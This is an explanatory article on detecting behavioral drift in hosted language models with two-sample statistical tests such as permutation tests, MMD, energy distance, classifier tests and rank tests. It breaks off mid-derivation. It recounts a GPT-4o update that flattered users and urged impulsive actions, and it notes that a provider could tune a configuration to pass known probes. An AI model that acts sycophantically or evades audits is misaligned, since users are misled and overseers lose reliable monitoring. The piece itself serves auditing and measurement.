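# Detecting drift in a deployed AI model's behavior with statistical tests against a fixed reference

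## Model drift and the reference it is measured against

Model drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI model answers the same questions. Companies that serve language models over the internet revise them often, sometimes without announcing it, and most users cannot inspect the model itself. But users can save a sample of its earlier answers, collect new answers to the same questions, and use a statistical test to decide whether both samples could have come from the same source.

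An update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows why drift detection is useful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model's name never changed, and OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

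OpenAI's GPT-4o update had passed review. It combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial individually. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. OpenAI did not need a drift test to know that the model had changed, because it had made the change itself. But as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out, outside researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Anthropic has also published incident reports about degraded answers from its own models.

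### From a name to a distribution

An endpoint is the address that users query to reach a provider's named model. Unlike a version number in ordinary software, which identifies one fixed program, the name of a hosted model only routes the request to a configuration, which is everything behind the endpoint that shapes the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis list the model weights (the numbers learned in training), system prompts, any retrieval system that fetches documents, classifiers that block misuse, sampling settings, and serving software and hardware. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, add the tokenizer, which cuts text into units, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. Providers change these parts on their own schedules, and even a dated version name does not guarantee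 that they stay the same.

The same configuration can give different answers to the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the serving software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, before any filter acts on it, is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, written P(y | x). The configuration and prompt together therefore fix a probability distribution over answers, and drift is a change in that distribution over time for the same prompts.

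A drift test compares two output distributions. The reference distribution, P, is that of the model or configuration the tester trusts, and Q is that of the endpoint now. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) allows P to come either from published weights that the tester runs privately or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. If the weights are secret, an outsider can use only the earlier endpoint. In both cases, the tester has only a sample from P, called the reference set, which consists of stored prompts and a finite number of outputs from the trusted configuration. A prompt sent to measure the model is called a probe.

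*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties who would want to detect drift. One is a development team that fine-tunes its own model (trains it further on new data) and worries about side effects in areas it did not mean to change. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only by querying it. Both have to decide which version of the model to trust as the reference, and they can't settle that with a statistical test. For example, someone who collected a reference set from GPT-4o on 26 April 2025 could have detected drift on 30 April because the older model had been restored by then. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists both detecting drift and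 setting baselines as unsolved problems.

### What drift is not

The literature uses "drift" loosely. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of ways in which the measurement of AI systems fails, uses "model drift" for both unannounced updates by the provider and shifts in what users ask. These are different events with different remedies. Suppose a model refuses 50% of medical questions and 2% of cooking questions. If medical questions grow from 10% to 30% of the traffic and cooking questions make up the rest, the overall refusal rate rises from 6.8% to 16.4%, even though the model has not changed.

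The pairs of prompts and answers passing through a service follow the distribution π(x)P(y | x), where π(x) is the share of prompt x in the traffic and P(y | x) is the probability that the service answers x with y. Users change π and the provider changes P(y | x), so a shift in live traffic could come from either. Gao and colleagues use fixed probes and draw the prompts for both samples from the same π, so any difference between the underlying distributions must come from P(y | x).

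A change in π is usually called data drift. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that monitors it for a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. The system labels each interaction along 21 dimensions, such as intent, formality and query length. A language model assigns most of the labels, so that nobody has to read private conversations. The system then compares the distribution of these labels in live traffic with their distribution in the company's offline test set. A close match means that the test questions resemble the real ones, but it doesn't show whether the model still answers them as it did last month.

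Ordinary randomness is not drift either. Sampling normally produces different answers to the same prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this intended randomness from an unintended kind, in which the probabilities themselves fluctuate between identical requests because the arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests share the batch and which processor runs them. As long as the fluctuation keeps the same pattern, it is part of P. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between such fluctuation and drift is less clear when a provider spreads requests over varied machines, and that some endpoints are better described as always somewhat unstable.

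Substitution is harder to separate from drift. A provider that sells access to one model may have served a cheaper one from the first day. The outputs then never change, so a comparison with last month's answers finds nothing, and only a reference from the genuine weights can expose the substitution. If the swap happens midway, the output distribution will almost certainly change and a drift test may well catch it, but the test cannot show that a swap caused the change or that anyone intended it. Ristea and Mavroudis count a change as drift only if the provider considers the endpoint to be serving the same model throughout. They also note that a provider who recognizes the probes can tune a new configuration to match the old one on exactly those prompts. Drift tests mostly assume that providers are not doing this.

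### Four awkward cases

A change to the system prompt counts as drift if it shifts the answers to the same prompts. The weights stay the same, but the system prompt is part of the configuration and can have a large effect on answers. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix, for example, replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", according to the old and new texts that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published side by side. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem, and the new wording was a stopgap until the rollback. On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorized edit to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The definition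 does not apply when a developer edits her own instructions, because she has changed the prompt she sends.

If a change reaches only 1% of users, as in the small trials that OpenAI describes running before a launch, whether the endpoint has drifted depends on how the provider picks the 1%. If it assigns whole accounts, a few customers get a different distribution from the rest, and a tester with a single account will see either no change or all of it. Drift then has to be defined relative to a point of access, such as an account, a region or a subscription tier. If the provider instead diverts 1% of requests at random, everybody's distribution becomes 0.99P + 0.01P′, where P′ is the new configuration's distribution. This drift is slight and easy to miss. A sample of 20 answers has an 82% chance of containing none from the new configuration, and a tester needs about 300 requests for a 95%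 chance of getting at least one.

Drift includes improvements. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes that companies test updates to hosted models as they would test any other software dependency, however, reserves "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. That definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to adopt an update, but it is less useful for measurement because it requires judging a change before establishing that one occurred. The judgment can also be wrong, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o, which was an improvement by most of the measures OpenAI had at launch.

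The last case is a numerical change too small for any user to notice, such as new hardware that shifts some probabilities in the fourth decimal place. Strictly, P and Q now differ, so this is drift. Chauvin and colleagues count every systematic difference as drift, whatever its source, arguing that any of them could affect reproducibility. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Under this definition, a sensitive enough test will flag changes that nobody cares about, and a tester who wants to ignore them has to set a tolerance in advance.

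### How a test reaches a decision

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, here that P = Q, meaning that nothing has changed. The tester picks a statistic that tends to grow as the two samples differ more, computes it, and then finds the p-value, which is how often a value at least that large would arise if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is at or below a cut-off α fixed beforehand, often 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change.

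The false alarm rate is the probability that the test reports a change when there is none, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. The test can also miss a real change. Power is the probability that it detects one, and it depends on the kind and size of the change and the number of answers.

For most statistics on text, nobody knows in advance how large a value chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this from the data. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference. Suppose a tester sends the same borderline request 20 times in January and 20 times in March, and the model refuses 4 times in January and 12 in March. The test proceeds as follows.

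1. Compute the statistic. The difference is 12 − 4 = 8 refusals.
2. Pool the 40 answers, 16 of which are refusals, and forget which month each came from.
3. Deal the answers into two new groups of 20 and compute the difference again.
4. Repeat for every possible division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference of at least 8 in either direction.

There are about 138 billion divisions, but the tester can use a formula instead of listing them all. The share of divisions with exactly k refusals in the first group is C(16, k) · C(24, 20 − k) / C(40, 20), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the shares for k ≤ 4 and k ≥ 12 gives 0.022. This is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

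For more complicated statistics there is no formula, so software tries a few thousand random shuffles of the labels. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the false alarm rate still stays at or below α if the original labeling counts as one of the shuffles. The p-value is then the number of random shuffles that reach the observed value, plus one, divided by the total number of random shuffles, plus one. Leshin and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues instead report the fraction without adding one, which can be zero and then overstates the evidence. The difference is slight with thousands of shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, but it matters when the cut-off is very strict. When there are several probes, Leshin and colleagues shuffle only among answers to the same probe, because answers to different probes are not interchangeable even when the model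 hasn't changed.

Hemerik and Goeman also note that the test is often conservative for discrete data, and refusal counts are an example. With 16 refusals in the pool, the next less extreme outcome is 5 against 11, which has a p-value of 0.105. Because no outcome has a p-value between 0.022 and 0.105, the nominal 5% test is actually a 2.2% test, with fewer false alarms but less power.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value is computed by assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test are true, and that a small value does not show which of them failed. The p-value of 0.022 is therefore not the probability that the model is unchanged. It could be just as small if the tester's own software had switched to a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling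 is) between January and March.

The opposite mistake, treating a failure to reject as evidence that nothing changed, does more harm in monitoring. Suppose the counts had been 4 of 20 and 8 of 20. Observed refusals have doubled, but the p-value is 0.30 and the test does not reject. With the same proportions and ten times the data, 40 of 200 against 80 of 200, the p-value falls below 0.0001. The smaller sample gives the test less power. At α = 0.05, a test on 20 answers from each period has about a 65% chance of detecting a rise in the true refusal rate from 20% to 60%, and about a 19% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. A test may also miss a change that affects prompts outside the probe set or behavior other than refusals, such as flattery.

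## Statistics that compare two samples of model output

A refusal count misses changes in wording, format or content, so a tester needs a statistic that compares whole texts to detect them. Software can score how similar two texts are, and those scores are enough to estimate how far apart two distributions of texts are, even though texts cannot be averaged.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Let φ(y) be a list of numbers that describes an answer y, such as how often each word occurs in it. Averaging these lists over the reference distribution P gives a vector μ_P, and averaging them over the endpoint's current distribution Q gives μ_Q. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared distance between the two averages:

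MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = μ_P·μ_P + μ_Q·μ_Q − 2 μ_P·μ_Q

Nobody has to write these vectors down, which is fortunate because they can be enormous. A kernel k(y, y′) scores the similarity of two answers, and it equals the product φ(y)·φ(y′) for some choice of φ. If y and y′ are independent answers from P, the average of k(y, y′) is μ_P·μ_P. The other two products work the same way. With z and z′ drawn from Q, and E standing for the average over random draws,

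MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy between the old answers (P) and the new answers (Q) is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. It is zero if old and new answers resemble each other as much as answers within each set do. Gao and colleagues call this squared quantity MMD.

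To estimate it, a tester replaces each expectation with an average over pairs in the samples. For m reference answers and n new ones, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which applies MMD to the queries reaching an AI service, gives the estimator as

1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(yᵢ, zⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. An answer is always perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would inflate the similarity within each sample and make even identical distributions look different.

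Suppose the reference set contains three answers to one prompt, "I can help", "I can try" and "I will help", and the endpoint now returns "I cannot help", "I cannot say" and "We cannot help". If each word is one token, the Hamming kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same word.

1. Within the reference set, the three pairs score 2, 2 and 1, an average of 5/3.
2. Within the new sample, the three pairs also score 2, 2 and 1, again an average of 5/3.
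3. Between the samples, the nine pairs score 10 in total, an average of 10/9.
4. The estimate is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 10/9 = 10/9, or about 1.11.

A permutation test then checks whether 1.11 (10/9) is unusual. The six answers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. The true split and its mirror image give 10/9 and every other split gives less, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three answers on each side, because the mirror image always ties with the original. Some of the shuffled splits give −5/9. An estimate of the squared MMD can be negative even though the true value cannot, and a tester should often expect a slightly negative estimate from an unchanged model.

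When a test uses several prompts, Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero for any two answers to different prompts. The statistic then sums a separate discrepancy for each prompt, so it never compares an answer to a cooking question with an answer to a medical one.

### What each kernel can detect

A test based on MMD responds only to differences between μ_P and μ_Q, so the choice of kernel determines which changes it can find. The coarsest choice scores each answer 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, as when counting refusals. The squared MMD is then the squared difference between the two pass rates. This suits a tester who cares only about whether generated code runs, for example, but it cannot distinguish two models that fail different problems equally often.

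For the Hamming kernel, φ has one entry for every combination of position and token, and μ_P lists how often each token occurs at each position. In the example, most of the difference comes from the second word, which is "cannot" in every new answer and in none of the old ones. The kernel does not capture which tokens occur together at different positions. Suppose a model used to answer "yes safe" and "no unsafe" equally often, and now answers "yes unsafe" and "no safe" equally often. Each word is as common at its position as before, so the squared MMD is exactly zero, and collecting more data would not help detect that the model now contradicts itself.

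The Hamming kernel also depends on alignment. "I can help" and "Yes I can help" match at no position, because the extra word shifts the rest. An all-substrings kernel avoids this by counting every run of tokens that two answers share, wherever it occurs. The two answers above share six runs: the three single words, "I can", "can help" and "I can help". If a run occurs several times, the kernel multiplies its counts in the two answers. This kernel takes much more computation, and Gao and colleagues ran only 20 simulations with it, compared with 100 for the others.

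The one-hot kernel is at the opposite extreme from the pass/fail check. It scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between an answer's probabilities under P and Q.

The all-substrings and one-hot kernels are both universal, which means that the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. With enough data, a universal kernel therefore detects any change, but a tester may have only ten answers per prompt. In the worked example, all six answers are different, so the one-hot kernel gives zero for every pair, the MMD estimate is zero however the answers are shuffled, and the p-value is 1. This is normal when answers are long. If a prompt has 10,000 equally likely answers, ten old and ten new ones form 190 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is about 2%.

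The one-hot kernel works well when there are few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to audit AI agents by recording which tool the agent chooses from a fixed set. The same choices recur often, and the statistic reduces to the squared distance between two lists of frequencies. For free text, a kernel that counts similar outputs as partial matches usually works better, even though it can never detect some changes.

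### Tests on known changes

Gao and colleagues measured how these kernels perform on known changes to a model. Each prompt gave a model the first 100 characters of a passage from the English, German, Spanish, French or Russian Wikipedia and asked it to continue the paragraph. Each of the two samples in a test contained 250 answers of up to 50 tokens, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. The sampling temperature was 1 and the cut-off α was 0.05. The researchers compared a reference, the published model at full 32-bit precision, with the same model stored at 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight and with a watermarked version, which has a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognize its own text later. They used five open-weight models from Mistral and Meta and repeated the tests on ten sets of prompts.

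Most of the p-values came from drawing fresh pairs of samples from the reference model instead of shuffling labels. This requires far more reference answers than an outside tester would normally have stored, but a smaller run with permutation tests gave similar power.

The Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% across the alternatives, the highest of the five statistics compared, two of which were classical tests on counts of identical answers. The small-sample problem clearly affected the one-hot kernel. On the Wikipedia prompts in all five languages, it detected the watermark in 4% of trials, the 4-bit version in 5% and the 8-bit version in 4%, while the Hamming kernel detected them in 100%, 93% and 79%. On prompts that asked for code, where answers repeat more often, the one-hot kernel's detection rates rose to 46%, 77% and 16%.

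The median doesn't show the large differences between models. The table gives the power of the Hamming test for the original five models and the three that Gao and colleagues added, with the false alarm rate in the last column.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
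| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B no more often than it flagged an unchanged model. The same 8-bit method was easy to detect in Llama-3 8B but almost undetectable in Llama-3.1 8B. A tester therefore cannot assume that the test's power on one model holds for another, even in the same family.

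This statistic had much less power against the 16-bit version, and its power grew slowly with more data. The other statistics eventually reached perfect power on this change, so the two precisions do produce different text, but the difference barely shows in token frequencies at each position. Whether this is a serious failure depends on the tester's purpose. When Gao and colleagues later audited 31 commercial endpoints, they treated 16-bit weights as an acceptable way to serve a model.

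Power also depended on the prompts. With English passages alone, the Hamming test detected a 4-bit version in 49% of trials and an 8-bit version in 11%. With French passages alone, it detected both in every trial. Detection was not consistently harder on more open-ended tasks. Adding prompts while keeping ten answers for each increased power.

Gao and colleagues also tested a more flexible measure of similarity than a count of matching positions. It was based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. It had low power, between 11% and 19% in eight of nine comparisons. The likely reason is that they computed similarity as e raised to minus the edit distance. Two answers 30 edits apart score about one ten-trillionth, so on long answers the measure behaves almost like exact match.

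The Hamming test could detect fine-tuning after only a little training. Llama-3 8B was trained at a low learning rate on 1,000 examples of either computer code or Wikipedia passages not used as test prompts. After one pass through the data (42 optimization steps), the test detected the change in more than half of trials, even when the model was trained on code and tested on Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning a model for one task can therefore change its answers on others. Temperature changes were easier to detect, and the test caught a shift from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of trials.

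Different models divide text into different tokens, so Gao and colleagues had to count matching characters instead. This makes the comparison harder, because the test's power falls as the space of possible outputs grows. They compared pairs from a pool of 13 models, five of them from OpenAI. The test still detected swaps in 100% of trials, except between Llama models, where power ranged from 53% to 100% and depended on which model of the pair was the reference.

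The statistic estimates a distance, so it can also indicate how different two models are. With 100 answers per prompt, models from the same family were usually closer together than models of similar size from different families. The values have no natural unit, but distances between known models provide a scale. For example, Llama-3 8B was about 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a value of 0.03 between two supposedly identical Llama endpoints would be large. Neither a distance nor a p-value shows whether the new answers are worse.

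### Energy distance on embeddings

Matching tokens treats "I'm unable to assist" and "I cannot help" as unrelated. The tester can instead pass each answer through an embedding model, a neural network that converts text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then compare the two sets of vectors.

Energy distance does this with ordinary distances between points. If X and X′ are independent embedded answers from the reference distribution, and Y and Y′ from the current one, it is

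2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

*On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (2025) credits Baringhaus and Franz with proving that the energy distance is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The formula is the MMD with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. In the earlier example, let the distance between two answers be the number of positions at which they differ, which is 3 minus the Hamming kernel. The average distances are 17/9 between the samples and 4/3 within each, so the energy distance is 2 × 17/9 − 4/3 − 4/3, which is again 10/9. The two results match because every energy distance of this type corresponds to an MMD with a suitable kernel. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) cites a general proof of this.

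Leshin and colleagues compute the energy distance for each prompt and add up the results. They chose this statistic for their monitoring system because it is easy to interpret and has no parameters to set. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) applies an energy test to 100 embedded answers per query to check whether two wordings of a question produce the same distribution of answers.

The usual alternative for embeddings is the Gaussian kernel, or RBF, in which similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth σ. As *DistDNA* (2026) explains, a plain product of two embeddings detects only a shift in the average embedding, while the Gaussian kernel can distinguish any two distributions of embeddings. In practice, though, the bandwidth affects which differences dominate. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) examined a generative model's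 outputs at five temperatures. With σ² below 18, changes in how widely the outputs were spread carried 58% to 66% of the weight. At the common default, which sets the bandwidth from the median distance between points, they carried about 2%. A tester using the default might therefore miss that a model's answers have become more uniform if their average hasn't changed. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* averages over four bandwidths, from half to four times the default, so that the result depends less on one setting.

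With any embedding method, different texts can have the same embedding, and then no statistic computed from the embeddings can tell the texts apart, as *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) points out. The guarantee that energy distance is zero only for equal distributions applies to the embeddings, not to the texts. For instance, an embedding model that captures meaning may give nearly the same vector to a valid data file and a broken version that would crash the program reading it. The tester also has to run the embedding model and keep it fixed, since a new version would change the embeddings even if the endpoint had not changed.

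### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A tester can train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones instead of choosing a similarity measure in advance. If the classifier can do this on answers it has not seen before, the two distributions must differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure.

1. Label the reference answers 0 and the new answers 1, with equal numbers of each.
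2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the answers set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing.

If nothing has changed, the classifier has a 50% chance of getting each held-out answer right, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution without shuffling labels. Getting 60 of 100 right gives a p-value of 0.028. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, a test on 100 held-out answers has 64% power at α = 0.05. If its true accuracy is 55%, the power is only 26%, and raising it to about 94% takes 1,000 held-out answers.

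A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD. A product manager can understand "a classifier can identify the new version 60% of the time." The tester can also read the answers that the classifier labeled most confidently, which often show what changed.

The method needs more data because answers used to train the classifier cannot also be used to measure its accuracy. A flexible classifier can learn subtler differences but requires more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small samples for this reason. It adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic because it reflects only whether each guess was right, not how confident the classifier was.

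Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, calculated how much power a classifier-based test loses in a simple case, where two bell-shaped distributions differ only in their averages. They compared a standard linear classifier, trained on half of the data, with the best possible test. The classifier's power improved with more data at the same rate as the best test's, apart from a constant factor. The matching rate surprised them, since learning to classify seems harder than detecting a difference. For small shifts, their approximations imply that the classifier needs about 2.5 times as many samples to match the best test's power.

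Classifiers have done well at detecting large differences in language model output. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 96.8% accuracy in separating the answers of Qwen2.5-7B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Classifiers have done less well on small changes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues cite *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) for the finding that classifiers fail to identify quantized models. They also reject the approach for auditing because it takes too many requests. A classifier test that finds no difference may have missed a real one because the classifier was too weak.

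### Nearest neighbors and samples of unequal size

Drift tests often compare samples of unequal size. A tester may have thousands of stored reference answers but only a few dozen new ones, because each new answer takes time and money to collect. MMD can handle unequal samples, but Gao and colleagues found that collecting up to 40 times as many reference answers, with the endpoint's sample size fixed, raised the Hamming test's power only slightly.

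*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a statistic that treats the two samples differently, because it counts only the neighbors of reference answers. The tester embeds all the answers, pools them, and finds the k nearest neighbors of each reference answer. The statistic is the number of those neighbors that are also reference answers. If the model has not changed, the expected count is k · n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1), where n₁ is the number of reference answers and n is the total number of answers. For 200 reference answers, 50 new ones and k = 1, that is about 160. If the new answers have moved away from the reference answers, fewer of them are neighbors of reference answers, and the count rises toward 200.

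An older test by Henze also counts the new answers whose neighbors are new, but adding this second count can cancel the signal. Zakharov and colleagues drew 250 points from each of two bell-shaped distributions that differed only in their spread, in up to 2,500 dimensions. ASK-NN had the highest power of all the methods they tried, followed by MMD, and Henze's test had almost none. With many dimensions, points from the wider distribution are far from everything, including each other, so every point's nearest neighbor comes from the narrower one. If the new sample is the wider one, all 250 reference points have reference neighbors, about twice the 125 expected by chance, and none of the new points has a new neighbor. The combined count is 250, almost exactly the count expected in Henze's test when nothing has changed.

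The same geometry means ASK-NN can miss a drop in variety, such as one caused by a cut in temperature. When the new answers are less varied than the old ones, the reference points' nearest neighbors are new points, so the count falls toward zero, and a test that rejects only for high counts doesn't detect the change. The simulations included only increases in spread. A tester could check for decreases by running the test a second time with the samples swapped, but each run would then need a stricter cut-off.

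ASK-NN was weaker than MMD when only the average shifted. The normal approximation for its p-values gave the wrong false alarm rate on embedded research abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4, but shuffling the labels corrected it. Zakharov and colleagues designed the method for samples of unequal size but used equal ones in their simulations, and they have not tested it on model updates. So far, its main proven advantages are speed and lower memory use on large samples.

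### Ranking answers with a local copy of the model

A tester who can run the reference model privately can generate as many reference answers as needed and compute the model's probability of giving any particular answer. Gao and colleagues tried several tests that compared the endpoint's answers with these probabilities, but the best of them beat the sample-based tests only with fewer than 1,000 answers. They suspect a bias, because the tester can feasibly compute probabilities only for the answers that occurred.

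In the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, the tester requests one answer from the endpoint for each of 100 prompts and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the local model. The tester then scores all 101 answers using the local model, which ranks every possible token at each position from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in it, so the score is low for predictable text and high for surprising text. Zhu and colleagues chose this score over four others, including plain log probability, because it best separated models from their altered versions.

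Next, the tester finds what fraction of the local scores lie below the endpoint's score, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts these fractions r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. With n fractions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

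ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four fractions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the statistic takes its minimum value, 0.02. Fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because all of the endpoint's answers are less likely than usual under the local model.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the Hamming MMD on everyday chat prompts, giving each test 100 requests to the endpoint. They averaged each test's power over a range of scenarios, from a dishonest provider diverting no requests to another model to diverting all of them. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test's average power was 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, against 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for MMD. With a hidden system prompt designed to remove the model's safeguards, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions,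 where no average exceeded 0.16.

The comparison somewhat favors the rank test, because MMD used its 100 requests on ten prompts with ten answers each, while the rank test covered 100 prompts and drew on 10,000 local answers. Some of the rank test's advantage may come from its wider range of prompts, since Gao and colleagues found that more prompts help MMD too. Sending each prompt only once also makes the probes look like ordinary traffic, so they are harder for a provider to recognize than the same question asked ten times.

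The two tests gave very different results for one live endpoint, a copy of Mistral 7B served by Hugging Face. MMD found a difference in every trial, and the rank test found one in 19% of trials. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted the matches that the Hamming kernel counts. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. The original MMD result was misleading for someone checking which weights the provider is running, but it correctly detected a change that matters to someone whose software depends on the exact text.

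The rank test can miss a change that does not affect the scores, because two very different answers can be equally likely under the reference model. The local copy must also be configured exactly as the endpoint should be, with the same temperature and prompt formatting. The test's greatest limitation is that it requires the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it to compare a closed model such as GPT-4o with an earlier version.

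## Why tests lose power in high dimensions

A test on whole answers works in a space of m × V^L possible pairs of prompt and answer, where m is the number of prompts, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and L is the answer length in tokens. The main experiments of Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and answers of 50 tokens, which gives more than 10^256 pairs. Most of these are gibberish that no model would produce, but even a model with only two plausible tokens at each position could give 2^50, or about 10^15, different answers to one prompt, so a sample of a few hundred would almost never include the same answer twice.

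The tester has to compare answers by their features, such as the token at each position or the coordinates of an embedding. These features often number in the hundreds or thousands, and most vary from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to drift.

### A fixed change among more noise

Suppose software describes each answer by d numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an update raises the average of one of them by 1. The tester collects n answers before the update and n after it, then measures the squared distance between the two averages, as MMD does with its simplest kernel.

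1. The update adds 1² = 1 to the squared distance, whatever the value of d.
2. Chance alone gives the difference between the averages a variance of 2/n in every coordinate. The squared differences therefore add up to about 2d/n even if nothing has changed. The tester can subtract this amount, because it is predictable.
3. The fluctuation around 2d/n is not predictable. For bell-shaped noise, each squared difference has a variance of 8/n², so the sum has a variance of 8d/n² and a standard deviation of √(8d)/n.
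4. The signal is therefore n/√(8d) times as large as the noise.

With 100 answers from each period, this ratio is 8.8 for d = 16 and 0.88 for d = 1,600. Restoring it to 8.8 takes 1,000 answers from each period, because the sample needed grows as the square root of d.

The test needs just under 40 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the update at α = 0.05 when d = 16, and about 290 when d = 1,600. The increase is a little under tenfold because the shifted coordinate adds some noise of its own, which matters more when there are few other coordinates. A tester who knew which coordinate would change could ignore the rest and would need only about 16 answers in both cases.

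### Estimating a distance and testing whether it is zero

Kernel and distance tests also lose power as dimensions are added, although many researchers once believed they did not. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced the belief partly to a confusion between estimation and testing. The error in an estimate of MMD shrinks as 1/√n in every dimension, but the true MMD shrinks as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. The confusion can arise because deciding whether the average of a bell curve is zero is easier than estimating that average, so good estimates seem to imply good tests.

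The Gaussian kernel scores two points as e^(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between them and σ is the bandwidth. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of d coordinates, and the average moves by a distance δ, then

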